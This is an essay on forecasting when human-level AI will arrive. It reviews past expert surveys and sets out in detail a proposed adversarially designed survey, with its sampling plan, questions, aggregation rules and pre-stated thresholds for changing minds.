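In October 2023, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an 80% chance by 2110, if nothing seriously disrupted science. Those asked directly about the next ten years gave an average chance of 18%, but many said 0% and many said 50% or more. Researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance by 2116.

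This takes three sentences, but a reader who sees only "2047" misses the survey's other findings.

### A survey that both sides could accept

A sceptic and a believer are more likely to trust a survey if they design it together before either sees any answers, and they should find it easier to agree on a questionnaire than on the answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, suggests adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that its own rounds of questions could not resolve.

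The designers could choose 2,000 people at random from the past year's authors at leading conferences on machine learning, robotics and AI ethics. That is a tenth of the number AI Impacts contacted, and few enough to telephone those who ignore the emails. If 800 reply, half of them will answer in probabilities. If those answers have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, the random error in the average ten-year chance will be about two points either way. A larger sample would reduce that error, but a higher response rate would do more to reassure sceptics who suspect that only enthusiasts reply. The designers should publish separate results for universities and companies.

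Survey organisers should also plan to question the same people again. Zhang and colleagues found that when 49 people who had answered in 2016 did so again in 2019, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, while the dates from two separate samples of researchers hardly differed. With only 49 people, the shift wasn't statistically significant.

**Invitation.** It should give no hint of whether the designers want early dates or late ones:

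> We are asking a random sample of researchers what they expect from computing and robotics in the coming decades. The survey takes about 20 minutes and pays $50. You don't need to have thought about the subject before. People who disagree about the subject designed the questions together and will publish all the results.

**Questions.** The survey needs a definition of human-level AI that excludes physical work, because AI could be dangerous without a body. It also needs an animal-level test that includes physical skills. The definition below is adapted from Zhang and colleagues, who used O*NET, a database of the tasks in current occupations.

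1. *Human-level AI exists when AI systems can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in O*NET at least as well as the typical person paid to do them in 2026, at no greater cost. Consider what is possible, even if nobody has adopted it. Allow for war, regulation and anything else that might delay or prevent it.*
   - Half of the respondents, chosen at random: *By what year is there a 10% chance that human-level AI will exist? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? You may answer "it already exists" or "never".*
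   - The other half: *What is the chance that human-level AI will exist by the end of 2036? By the end of 2051? By the end of 2076?*
2. *What is the chance that human-level AI will never exist?*
3. *A robot no bigger than a shoebox spends a week in each of ten kitchens it has never seen, without human help. It passes if it escapes a swinging paddle, finds hidden batteries and keeps moving after losing a leg or wheel, at least as well as the average cockroach escapes, finds food and copes with injury. It may use any amount of electricity it can find. When will a robot pass?* (Each respondent gets the same format as in question 1.)
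4. *What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR has published by the end of 2027? Give three values, which you think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.*
5. *We will ask this survey's respondents again in 2031. What is the chance that most of them will then say human-level AI exists?*
6. *Before today, how much had you thought about when human-level AI might arrive? How worried were you that AI might cause a catastrophe?*

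The designers can score question 4 within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it wants to identify the forecasters who do best on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics. It may learn less about human-level AI from the scores than it hopes, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between the dates people gave for narrower milestones and the dates they gave for human-level machine intelligence. A survey should include several short-term questions that ask when somebody will publicly achieve a result. AI Impacts instead asks when a task will be "feasible", which nobody can check if no laboratory has tried it.

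Question 5 follows titotal's advice to ask separately for the chance of an event and for the panel's verdict. Question 6 comes last so that thinking about catastrophe can't affect the dates respondents give. It also lets the designers compare worried respondents with unworried ones.

**Combining the answers.** The designers should publish their rules before sending the invitations. Zhang and colleagues had planned to average probabilities and switched to medians later. They said so openly and reported both results, but a suspicious reader could still wonder whether they would have switched if the first result had looked different. The rules could be:

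- Draw each person's curve through all three points and level it off at 100% minus their answer to question 2.
- If someone's probabilities fall over time, or contradict question 2, ask them to correct their answers before they continue. In 2023, AI Impacts had to throw out answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell.
- Average the curves within each format, then give the two formats equal weight.
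- Publish the average chance by 2036, the 50% year, the middle half of individual answers and the average chance of "never", along with the median curve and the anonymous data.

Before the survey opens, each side should publish the result that would change its mind and how likely it thinks that result is. The sceptic might write: "If respondents who weren't worried beforehand put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 above 10% on average, I will support a large safety programme now." The believer might write: "If the average is below 3%, even among the respondents who do best on the short-term questions, I will accept that most of this money should go elsewhere for the next five years."

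With these thresholds, an average of 6% in both groups would change nobody's mind. The two sides could negotiate closer thresholds before the survey, perhaps 5% and 7%. If neither side will change its threshold, they probably disagree about how dangerous human-level AI would be or what a safety programme could achieve, and they should argue about that before paying 800 researchers to estimate when it will arrive.
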